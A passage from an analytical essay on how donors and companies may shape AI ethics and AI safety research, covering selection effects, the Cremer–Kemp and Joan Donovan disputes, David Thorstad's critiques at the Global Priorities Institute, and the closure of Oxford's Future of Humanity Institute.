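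These newer studies also measure contact. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that a better design would compare the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. For foundations, the equivalent would compare scholars' published views before and after their first large grant.

### The charge against MIT's Media Lab

Company interests can also reach scholars through philanthropy, according to Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at MIT's Media Lab. In *How Big Tech Manipulates Academia to Avoid Regulation*, published in The Intercept in December 2019, Ochigame argued that academic talk of "ethical AI" helped technology companies avoid binding rules. Funders of the lab's joint ethics program with Harvard included the Knight and Hewlett foundations and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

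Abdalla and Abdalla repeat some of Ochigame's evidence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. He also asked Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, whether to fund a certain professor. That professor later became an adviser to the Pentagon's innovation board, as did Ito. The evidence also covers the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies set up with universities and charities as members. Non-corporate members concluded that they had no power in it and that their presence mainly gave it legitimacy.

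In these episodes, a rich man with ties to Google asked insiders whom to support. This is good evidence of donor selection, but it does little to show that anyone's findings changed. The Partnership on AI was also separate from the Media Lab's program and had different funders.

Google has denied that its work with universities is "driven by policy influence in any way". A former employee of its policy department disputed this and described using a professor to influence policy. One defense of the Media Lab's program is that it had several funders, and that the Knight and Hewlett foundations had no AI products to protect. This defense is weaker for Hoffman, since Microsoft had bought LinkedIn in 2016.

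Companies can also use honest research for their own ends. Schmidt once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. The paper may have been sound, and its author may not have known that Schmidt would use it. To show that the Media Lab's researchers served company interests, a critic would need to find that they opposed binding rules more often than similar scholars without such funding.

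Some critics extend the charge to all of computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who believe that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream publications. The high rates of company contact in the Grey Hoodie study are consistent with that, but also with companies hiring and funding the best-known people.

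### How selection works without orders

Donors who fund people they agree with can change a field even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose 100 equally able scholars apply to a donor for money to study AI. Half of them think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and half doubt it. The donor shares the worry and reads every proposal in good faith, but the worried scholars' projects seem more important to her. She funds 30% of those and 10% of the doubters' projects, or 15 worried scholars and five doubters. Worried scholars were half of the applicants but are three-quarters of the recipients.

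The odds of a view among funded scholars equal its odds among applicants, multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for applicants who hold it to the rate for those who don't. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio is 3, so the odds among funded scholars are 3 to 1. Those scholars then publish more, win permanent posts and train students, many of whom share their outlook. If the next applicants resemble the funded scholars and the donor's preferences stay the same, the odds in the second round will be 9 to 1, meaning 90% of funded scholars will be worried.

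Philosophers of science have studied how companies can influence research through funding. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner's idea of "industrial selection", in which a company finds scientists whose existing methods tend to give results it likes and pays them to do more of the same. Their methods need not be bad. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that the company can otherwise leave the scientists alone, and that the effect grows as they rise to positions of prestige.

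Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that companies concentrated their support on a few people, with the top 10% of authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more social media papers in the leading journals almost always had a company tie. Among the academics who edited such papers, 34% had ties, compared with 21% of authors. But the same numbers would appear if companies simply approached scientists who were already famous.

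If donors select scholars who already agree with them, those scholars should hold their views before the grant, whereas pressure from donors should shift views afterwards. The known AI safety case fits selection, since Open Philanthropy funded Stuart Russell at Berkeley partly because he already shared its concerns. Myers also found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction, which suggests that choosing people is much cheaper than converting them.

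A selection effect changes how much the funded scholars' agreement should count as evidence. With the acceptance rates above, we would expect 15 out of 20 funded scholars to think AI could cause a catastrophe even if the profession were evenly split, so an outsider could mistake their agreement for a strong expert consensus. The funded scholars may still be right, and if the donor has good judgment, her choices improve the subject.

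### All funders select

Defenders of private money correctly point out that every funder chooses what to support. The NIH picks topics for its targeted grants. Public agencies commonly favor applicants who already have company backing, according to *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022), so a company's choice of scholar can influence the government's. Governments also have their own priorities when they fund AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with $159 million from the UK's AI Safety Institute alone. In 2025 the British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

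If no funder is neutral, the number of independent funders and whether their preferences differ matter more. In the example above, if the worried donor paid for only half of the posts and a second funder with no preference paid for the rest, worried scholars would make up 62.5% of funded scholars after one round and 73% after two, instead of 75% and 90%. If the second funder preferred doubters as strongly as the first prefers worried scholars, the share would stay at 50%. But ten donors who all shared the first donor's preference would produce the same 75% and 90% as one donor.

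Counting donors can overstate how independent they are of one another. Russell's funding in 2016 was about as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal funders. Even that number may be too high for AI safety as a whole, because its donors and researchers grew out of the same few communities, as Campos and Schiff describe. Two foundations whose staff read the same forums and ask the same experts for advice will probably reject many of the same proposals.

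AI ethics has had more varied funders, though some of them are now pooling their money. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program. The newsletter writer bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, calls this about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety, but that compares a five-year total with a single year's spending. The program's $100 million a year would be less than the roughly $125 million that the comparison implies for Open Philanthropy. The program will widen scholars' choices if its members still make separate grants, but if they stop, scholars could have one funder in place of ten.

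The next large group of donors may have a commercial interest as well as shared views. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, discusses what happens when the staff of an AI company become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which depends on the company's value. They could fund critics of AI companies generously and still, without giving any instructions, favour critics whose proposals Anthropic could accept.

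AI research as a whole has far more funders than AI safety does. Public and non-profit bodies supported half of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas examined. A scholar who thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated can apply to the same public agencies as other computer scientists, but she will face much more competition there than a colleague with those fears who applies to a specialist donor.

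## Does dependence on a few donors discourage criticism?

Some researchers who depend on a few donors say that fear of losing funding keeps people quiet, while those donors say they do not punish critics. Both could be right, because researchers act on what they expect funders to do. The main testimony comes from two scholars of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The best counterevidence comes from an Oxford institute whose staff attacked the arguments behind its funding.

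### Why a researcher might stay quiet

Suppose a researcher has a year left on her contract at a center that gets nearly all its money from one foundation. She has drafted a paper arguing that the foundation's main reason for funding the subject is mistaken, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that publishing it would lose the center its next grant. If her next contract depends on that grant and would be worth £100,000 to her, publishing has an expected cost to her of £10,000. A professor with a permanent post could publish the same paper at almost no risk. If the center had five equal and independent funders, offending one would endanger only a fifth of its budget.

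Her colleagues have even more reason to worry. If 20 people work at the center on similar contracts, the other 19 together face an expected loss of £190,000, and none of them will get credit for the paper. Much of the pressure to hold back may therefore come from friends and senior colleagues, without the foundation knowing.

The 10% is a guess that she is unlikely to test. If she drops the paper, she never learns how the foundation would have reacted, and the foundation cannot reassure her about a paper it has never seen. An unjustified fear can therefore last for years. Claudine Gay's "quiet veto" works similarly, except that administrators are the ones who imagine the donor's reaction.

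A dropped paper leaves no public record, so outsiders have to rely on people who describe their own fear or their colleagues', and the most frightened people are the least likely to speak. Witnesses can also be wrong about why a paper was dropped, since colleagues may have discouraged it because it was weak. A shortage of critical papers does not prove that researchers are afraid, either. They might agree with the funder, perhaps because the funder chose people who did.

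### Cremer and Kemp's account

In December 2021 two early-career researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published a critique of their own field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, the field's oldest and most influential, because they thought it mixed particular moral values into its analysis of risk.

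Cremer, in a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, described how colleagues had reacted to the drafts. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Some reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments, while others accused the pair of bad intentions. Several said that effective altruism welcomed criticism, then tried to stop the paper, largely for fear of offending funders. These people, often senior scholars, said in private that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, added that people had warned the pair that their institutions might vanish.

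Cremer and Kemp did not accuse any funder of threatening them or name the people who had pressed them, and they wrote that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. One commenter asked what their phrase "tried to prevent" meant and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. The phrase could cover anything from a worried mentor's plea to a director's order, and only the order would clearly have violated their academic freedom.

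Funders replied in the same discussion. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said the account pained him and offered to help people find money for critical work. Another grantmaker wrote that he would not count such criticism as "a black mark" against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. An Open Philanthropy representative wrote that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy" and welcomed the paper's publication. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also wanted to fund critiques.

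These replies are some evidence that the fears were exaggerated, since a funder who punished the pair after such a public promise would have looked very bad. But the promises came after publication, when the pair had already taken the risk. The senior scholars who warned them presumably knew the funders fairly well and still expected trouble. Even if the scholars were wrong, their warnings would have been enough to stop a more cautious pair.

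Reviewers may instead have objected mainly to the paper's quality. The commenter who had asked about the threat thought it covered too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a negative reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism. That fits her account, but the same pattern would appear if the people who knew the criticised arguments best had found the most mistakes.

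The commenters also disagreed about whether funders should support their critics. One argued that donors may properly stop funding people who make consistently bad arguments. Another pointed out that nobody expects an animal rights foundation to fund people who don't care about animals. Others replied that a funder may choose the topic but should judge the research by its rigor, whatever its conclusion. This rule is hard to apply because a funder judges rigor partly by its own beliefs. If it is confident that advanced AI is dangerous, it will suspect that a paper concluding otherwise contains an error.

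Other people have reported similar fears. Cremer wrote that many in the movement had privately thanked her and Kemp but would not dare to write such a paper themselves. In a January 2023 forum post, *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, an anonymous group wrote that they expected many readers to agree with their criticisms but stay silent for fear of losing their careers, future funding and access to the community. They gave the same reason for hiding their own names. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* argues that the movement rewards mild criticism and neglects deeper criticism. One of its main examples is Cremer and Kemp, so it adds little independent evidence.

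### Joan Donovan and Harvard

Joan Donovan says Harvard treated her in the way that self-censoring researchers fear. Donovan studies online misinformation, and until August 2023 she ran the Technology and Social Change project at Harvard's Kennedy School, a school of public policy. In Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University’s Kennedy School* (2023), her lawyers alleged that the school closed the project to protect its relationships with donors tied to Meta, Facebook's parent company. They addressed the complaint to the US Secretary of Education and Harvard's then president, Claudine Gay.

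The dispute began on October 29, 2021, when Donovan spoke to the Dean's Council, a group of the school's leading supporters. She was planning a public archive of internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked. Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications and policy until 2018, was in the audience. According to The Logic's *I became a target*, the dean, Douglas Elmendorf, emailed her nine days later with questions about her methods, including how she could define misinformation when there was "no independent arbiter of truth". Donovan noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had also used the phrase "arbiter of truth".

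On December 7, 2021, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, committed $500 million to Harvard for an AI institute. Donovan told The Logic that the money would arrive over 15 years. That averages about $33 million a year and would give the university a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the donor. According to the complaint, Elmendorf froze Donovan's hiring and fundraising in August 2022 and told her that she did not have academic freedom. Her job ended a year later, although she says her contract ran until the end of 2024.

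Harvard Kennedy School called the allegations of donor interference false. It said its rules require a faculty member to lead every research project, and that Donovan was a staff member. It said it looked for a new faculty leader without success after the project's original one left, then gave the project more than a year to wind down. It also denied firing her. According to *Joan Donovan*, an encyclopedia entry, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any involvement. *Whistleblower*, an Associated Press report in the Inquirer, adds that the Kennedy School said it received none of the $500 million. Donovan said she had raised $12 million for her work and knew of no search for a new leader.

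The strongest evidence against Donovan's account is a recording of the October meeting. She had said that Schrage monopolised the discussion and kept speaking angrily. Stephanie Lee of the Chronicle of Higher Education watched the video, and Hot Air, a partisan blog, quotes her findings at length in *Leading misinformation expert accused of misinformation* (2024). According to Lee, Schrage said that he disagreed with much of the analysis, asked questions for three minutes and did not mention the leaked files. Donovan then answered without interruption for five and a half minutes. She told Lee that she stood by her declaration.

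Harvard also later published the archive of leaked documents, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to please Meta. Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who worked on the archive with Donovan, denied Donovan's account, according to Quartz.

Some of the evidence favors Donovan. Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* (2023) reported that the dean could make exceptions to the rule on faculty leaders by designating someone else. The rule therefore allowed Elmendorf to close the project but did not require him to. Semafor also quoted an email from January 2023 in which he referred to "my earlier decision about not raising the profile of your projects". He might have had reasons unrelated to Meta, since misinformation research had become a partisan issue. But Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, gave the school more than $5 million between 2012 and 2018, and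 Elmendorf had been her undergraduate adviser. Semafor found no clear evidence linking Donovan's removal to the archive.

*Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reported that the Department of Education would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and that the Massachusetts attorney general's office said it was reviewing the complaint. Neither is known to have announced a finding.

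On this record, the case is weak evidence of donor interference. It is better evidence that a researcher without a faculty post is vulnerable even when her own funders are satisfied, since Donovan had raised her own money and, by her account, took none from social media companies. The episode may still have discouraged criticism by others. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that more than 100 Harvard affiliates called for Elmendorf's resignation. A researcher who believed Donovan would have had reason to be careful about criticizing Meta.

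### Critics inside the Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, but its researchers still published prominent attacks on ideas that Open Philanthropy's program depended on. David Thorstad joined GPI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that it was "mostly a job" at first. The job included work on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. He came to the topic through the job but did not come to agree with longtermists.

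In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a working paper GPI released in November 2022, Thorstad (2022) criticised the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argued that its defenders relied on implausible assumptions about growth. GPI also published a plain-language summary by Riley Harris, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2024.

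His other main target was the arithmetic behind the claim that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly valuable. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) starts with an estimate by Nick Bostrom, who directed FHI. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the future holds about 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

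Thorstad objects that this tiny reduction applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, *r* must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15% to 20%, so the seemingly small reduction would require cutting the risk in every century by a factor of roughly 100,000.

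He also argued that people who estimate the value of reducing one risk often ignore the others. An influential study of a $250 billion program to cut biological risk by 1% estimated in one of its models that each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculated this assuming that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, so that many of the people the program saves would be killed by something else. The cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the program lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is five times as high, at $35,000 to $100,000. His benchmark for the best global health charities was about $100. Contrary to what most people would expect, a high estimate of extinction risk therefore weakens this argument for spending on one particular risk.

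*Ethics*, a leading philosophy journal, published a version of the paper in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute also lists three more of Thorstad's papers on longtermism and AI risk whose titles suggest criticism or limits, along with other researchers' papers on weaknesses in the longtermist case. Open Philanthropy's money plainly did not prevent all criticism of its ideas.

It is less clear whether GPI's example applies to researchers elsewhere. Thorstad's post was temporary, so he had to find another job, but philosophers usually find their next job in a philosophy department, where an article in *Ethics* helps. A researcher whose only realistic employers are AI safety centers with the same funder has much more to lose. The timing of Thorstad's papers is mixed evidence. The paper on the singularity came out about six months before Thorstad announced a critical blog and his move to a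 permanent-track post at Vanderbilt University in *Blog update* (2023). The paper on Bostrom's arithmetic came out two months after the announcement, when he no longer needed another grant-funded job.

Outsiders can also count only the critics who publish. Suppose ten researchers at one institute each have a serious criticism of the funder, and all ten publish it. At another institute, 40 researchers have one, but fear stops 30 of them from publishing. An outsider would see ten critical papers from each institute. GPI's papers show that its researchers could criticise, but not how many decided against it.

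Donors may also react differently to different kinds of criticism. In *Billionaire philanthropy*, written after he moved to Vanderbilt, Thorstad (2024) suggested that rich donors have "conservative biases" and find it difficult to criticise the systems that made them rich. He thought this might explain why effective altruism had reacted so mildly to critiques of its institutions. His own papers at GPI had attacked arguments, and a funder can accept that kind of criticism without giving up any power. Cremer, by contrast, had called for breaking up the big funding bodies and letting the community decide how to distribute money. Thorstad's idea would explain why her criticism met more resistance, but with only two cases, the difference could easily have other causes, such as the tone of the papers or GPI's academic reputation.

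Thorstad's criticism has at least drawn a friendly audience. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a reply to the paper on Bostrom's arithmetic, disagreed with him but called his objections "consistently thoughtful". Thorstad also received a $2,000 donation for the blog through Manifund, a funding platform, but that would not support a critic for long.

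### What data would settle the question

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety or existential risk researchers whether they have held back criticism of a funder. The survey by Bo and colleagues asked about shortages of money, not fear of losing it.

A useful survey would compare researchers who depend on one donor with researchers in the same subject who have permanent posts or several funders. The first question should be whether they have had a serious criticism of a major funder's views in the past few years, and the second whether they published, softened or dropped it. Without the first question, a donor who funds only people who agree with her would appear to cause no self-censorship, because her researchers would have nothing to censor.

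In such a small field, respondents would also worry that someone could identify them. A survey method called randomised response addresses this. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether the coin prompted a particular "yes", but the total still gives an estimate of the overall rate. If 60% say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 points and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of researchers have dropped a criticism.

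Protecting respondents' privacy makes the results less precise. With 200 respondents, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the difference between two groups of 200 would have a margin of about 19 points. A survey that size could miss a real gap between 20% and 35%. It might also be difficult to find 200 people in each group who had a criticism to publish.

Funders could test whether the fear is justified. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) could list the grantees who have publicly criticised its views and compare how often it renewed their grants with how often it renewed those of similar grantees who had not. An outside researcher would also need access to rejected applications, because the public list includes only grants that were awarded. If critics did as well as everyone else, publishing that result would reassure future critics more than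 a promise on a forum would.

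## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024 and has said very little about why. The most likely explanation is that FHI outgrew the faculty that administered it, and that its leaders neglected the relationship until it was beyond repair. Some former staff suspect that the faculty deliberately stifled the institute, but this is hard to test because nearly all the testimony comes from FHI's side. Lack of money was not the cause. FHI's largest donor was still making grants in 2021, after Oxford had stopped the institute from hiring, and much of the biggest gift in the history of the university's philosophy faculty went unspent.

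### Who paid for FHI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project on humanity's long-term prospects. The money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, the university's largest gift up to then. Anders Sandberg joined in 2006 and stayed until the institute closed. He wrote its final report, which he warned was neither unbiased nor complete.

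*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) breaks down the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016. The Oxford Martin School, which distributed Martin's money, supplied 60%, the insurance company Amlin 20% and private donors 20%. The listed sums total about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. They seem to leave out competitive grants, such as €2 million from the European Research Council and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

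Funders often expected work in return for this money. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg thought the research was useful but "not a natural fit". In the early years the staff also wrote papers on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them.

Open Philanthropy freed FHI from most of this. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million more in 2018, the philosophy faculty's largest donation ever. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes the second gift as a series of awards over three years, which could have brought in about £4.5 million a year, nearly 12 times the earlier average. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million at the start and earmarked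 the rest for recruiting staff.

More than half of the gift therefore depended on hiring, which the university controlled. By stopping FHI from recruiting, Oxford could also stop the donor's money without refusing any of it. Open Philanthropy lists the award at $12.25 million, roughly £9.3 million at the July 2018 exchange rate, or 70% of the maximum. The difference may be money that FHI never qualified for. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent, and he blames the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and the freezes that followed.

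### From the freeze to the closure

Just before the pandemic, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, in a crowded office. A freeze on its hiring and fundraising began in late 2020. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff about the freeze and reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his 2025 book on catastrophic risks, that it shocked them. He attributes it to the university, while FHI blamed the philosophy faculty in its closing statement.

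Outsiders could easily have mistaken the freeze for a pandemic delay. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page said that applications for the two-year training scheme would probably open in 2021, and that the timing was uncertain partly because of COVID. Open Philanthropy also kept giving. Good Ventures records a two-year grant of $3,121,861 for FHI's early-career programs. Open Philanthropy dates the grant to 2021, by which time FHI could not take on new scholars.

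A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute with short contracts. FHI usually hired people for two or three years and extended only about 30% of those contracts, because Sandberg and his colleagues found it nearly impossible to fire anyone at Oxford and wanted to take chances on people. If an institute has 40 people on two-year contracts, extends 30% of the contracts and hires nobody new, 12 people will be left after two years. FHI's decline didn't follow this pattern exactly, since the faculty occasionally agreed to an exception, but by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. In his farewell post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

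FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, studied how governments and companies should manage AI. It left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. In 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its own website.

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, along with an apology. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. A critic had found the email and was about to make it public. The university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any FHI work while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere.

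He returned a few months before the institute closed. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of FHI's closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer.

### What Oxford has said

The university has made only short statements about the closure, none of which gives a reason. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the university had taken a "difficult decision" and thanked the team for an important contribution (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). When Ough sent detailed questions, Oxford replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to talk to him.

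The only reason on record comes through Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and had denied that the old email played any part. Oxford has not contradicted him. This reason would be convenient for the university because it avoids any judgment of the research or the people. But Sandberg, who had no wish to help the university, had also written of the faculty's limited capacity for hiring, so the lack of capacity was probably real.

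A shortage of administrative capacity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Open Philanthropy gave FHI $400,000 for administrative and operational support, so a donor was willing to pay for some of the missing capacity. By 2023 the freeze had also caused some of the shortage, as FHI's own administrators left. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's operations and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

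### The case against the faculty's administration

FHI's staff blame the closure on a gradual "suffocation" by faculty bureaucracy. In their best-known example, one administrator jokingly defined a unit of work called "the Oxford" as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account within the faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that would be about 26 hours.

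The count of 308 emails is limited as evidence. It covers a single grant, which the staff presumably remembered because it was so bad, and nobody has counted the emails behind a similar grant elsewhere in Oxford. Some of the 308 may have been FHI's own mistakes and corrections.

A better example is an FHI project, led by Jan Kulveit, that forecast the spread of COVID-19 in the first wave. Kulveit wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers. Oxford's procedures stopped the expansion, though nobody there had objected to the topic or to any likely finding.

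Hiring rules also limited what FHI could study, since it wanted to combine philosophy with computer science, biology and economics. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, and hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic career. He adds that this sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. The philosophers had reason to worry about such appointments, since they would have struggled to judge how good a candidate in biosecurity was.

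### FHI's own mistakes

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI before he ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the institute caused many of its own problems. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier magazine article by Ough, quotes him as writing that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the man monthly and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible if somebody followed the process or told the right person in advance.

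His account deserves weight because he worked there for years, admired much of Bostrom's intellectual leadership and had no obvious reason to defend Oxford. But it covers an earlier period, and he accepts that the later friction may have become too entrenched for this approach to work.

The offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. Once, FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. A faculty would not close an institute over something this minor, but small irritations use up goodwill, and FHI needed a lot of it because it was constantly asking for exceptions on hiring, pay and grants.

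Some insiders hold Bostrom responsible. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had created the research scholars scheme, resigned in a letter to Bostrom, which he also shared with staff and a few allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put little effort into communication and prioritized his own research over relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, against Cotton-Barratt's wishes. Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

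The letter was written after the freeze began, so it cannot have caused the freeze, but it describes habits that went back much further. Other evidence supports its account. Singh knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times in five years because staff knew how much Bostrom disliked interruptions. Carla Cremer, the former FHI scholar whose critique of the field met resistance, thinks his stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political setting. Sandberg, who remained loyal, concedes in the final report that FHI invested too little in university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

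Bostrom gives a different account. He described the situation with the faculty as "intolerable" and told Ough he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were, in his view, throwing "sand into the gears". Both accounts can be accurate, because a faculty that a director has ignored for a decade may well write rules to restrain him.

### Disagreement over what counts as good research

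FHI and the faculty also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". An Oxford academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of the institute.

Bostrom designed FHI to shield its staff from ordinary academic duties, so they did no compulsory teaching and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals. In the early years, when money was short, faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and the institute had to choose people whose work other academics would understand. It produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money later allowed FHI to hire and publish more as it liked. This gave researchers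 more freedom, but it also removed one of the few constraints that had kept FHI's work recognisable to Oxford's philosophers.

In 2019, FHI's staff held a brainstorming session on threats to the institute, and many of them listed administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Somebody also wrote that too much of the research ended up in private Google documents and so had little wider effect. Ten people endorsed that worry, compared with 15 for the most popular suggestion. Some staff would therefore have agreed with an outside philosopher who thought that FHI published too little.

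This leaves open whether the work was good. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* reached far more readers than most philosophy does, and many people in AI safety think their field began at FHI. Cremer, by contrast, told Ough that a good part of the research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. Oxford has not published its own assessment.

### Did scandal close the institute?

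Neither Bostrom's email nor Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud can have caused the freeze, because both became public after it began. News reports of the closure still gave a lot of space to scandal, especially these two.

| Possible cause | When | Could it have caused the freeze of late 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Friction over paperwork | By 2011 | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy's largest grant, and the growth that followed | 2018 | Yes |
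| A new chair of the philosophy faculty | 2018 | Yes |
| The pandemic | 2020 | Yes, at first |
| Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter | August 2021 | No |
| Collapse of Bankman-Fried's company, FTX | November 2022 | No |
| Bostrom's old email becomes public | January 2023 | No |

Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after the new chair took over in 2018, but FHI also won its largest grant and began to expand quickly that year. Any chair might have become stricter with a unit growing so fast, and no evidence shows whether the chair or the growth was responsible. The pandemic could explain a pause of some months, since many universities stopped hiring in 2020, but not why FHI was still frozen years later while its neighbours recruited.

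Scandal may still have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew the contracts. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among those travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts. FHI also shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so his disgrace reflected on FHI too. Elon Musk's 2015 donation of £1 million had become another liability with the press. Administrators who already found FHI troublesome now had reason to fear embarrassment as well.

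The email harmed FHI most clearly by sidelining its director. For about seven months Bostrom could not speak to his staff, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director. FHI therefore had nobody with the authority to negotiate for its survival. Oxford's denial that the email was a reason for the closure is compatible with this, because the investigation could have ended FHI's last chance of survival even though it was resolved in Bostrom's favor. A former employee has said that the faculty was already formally reviewing FHI in early 2022, before either scandal, so closure may have been under discussion by then.

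### The approach to the vice-chancellor

During the freeze, FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give FHI more autonomy. Ough reports that, according to FHI staff, this "did not go down well with Oxford". Neither the university nor Open Philanthropy has given its own account, and it is not known what Open Philanthropy said or whether it mentioned money.

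In most disputes about donors, scholars complain that an outsider is trying to control them. In this case, the scholars asked the donor to step in, and they wanted the university to have less control. Open Philanthropy is not known to have sought a say over anyone's research or appointment. Its gift was for recruiting staff, so it could fairly ask why no one was being recruited. Oxford had publicly celebrated the donation, but its own rules then prevented FHI from using much of it.

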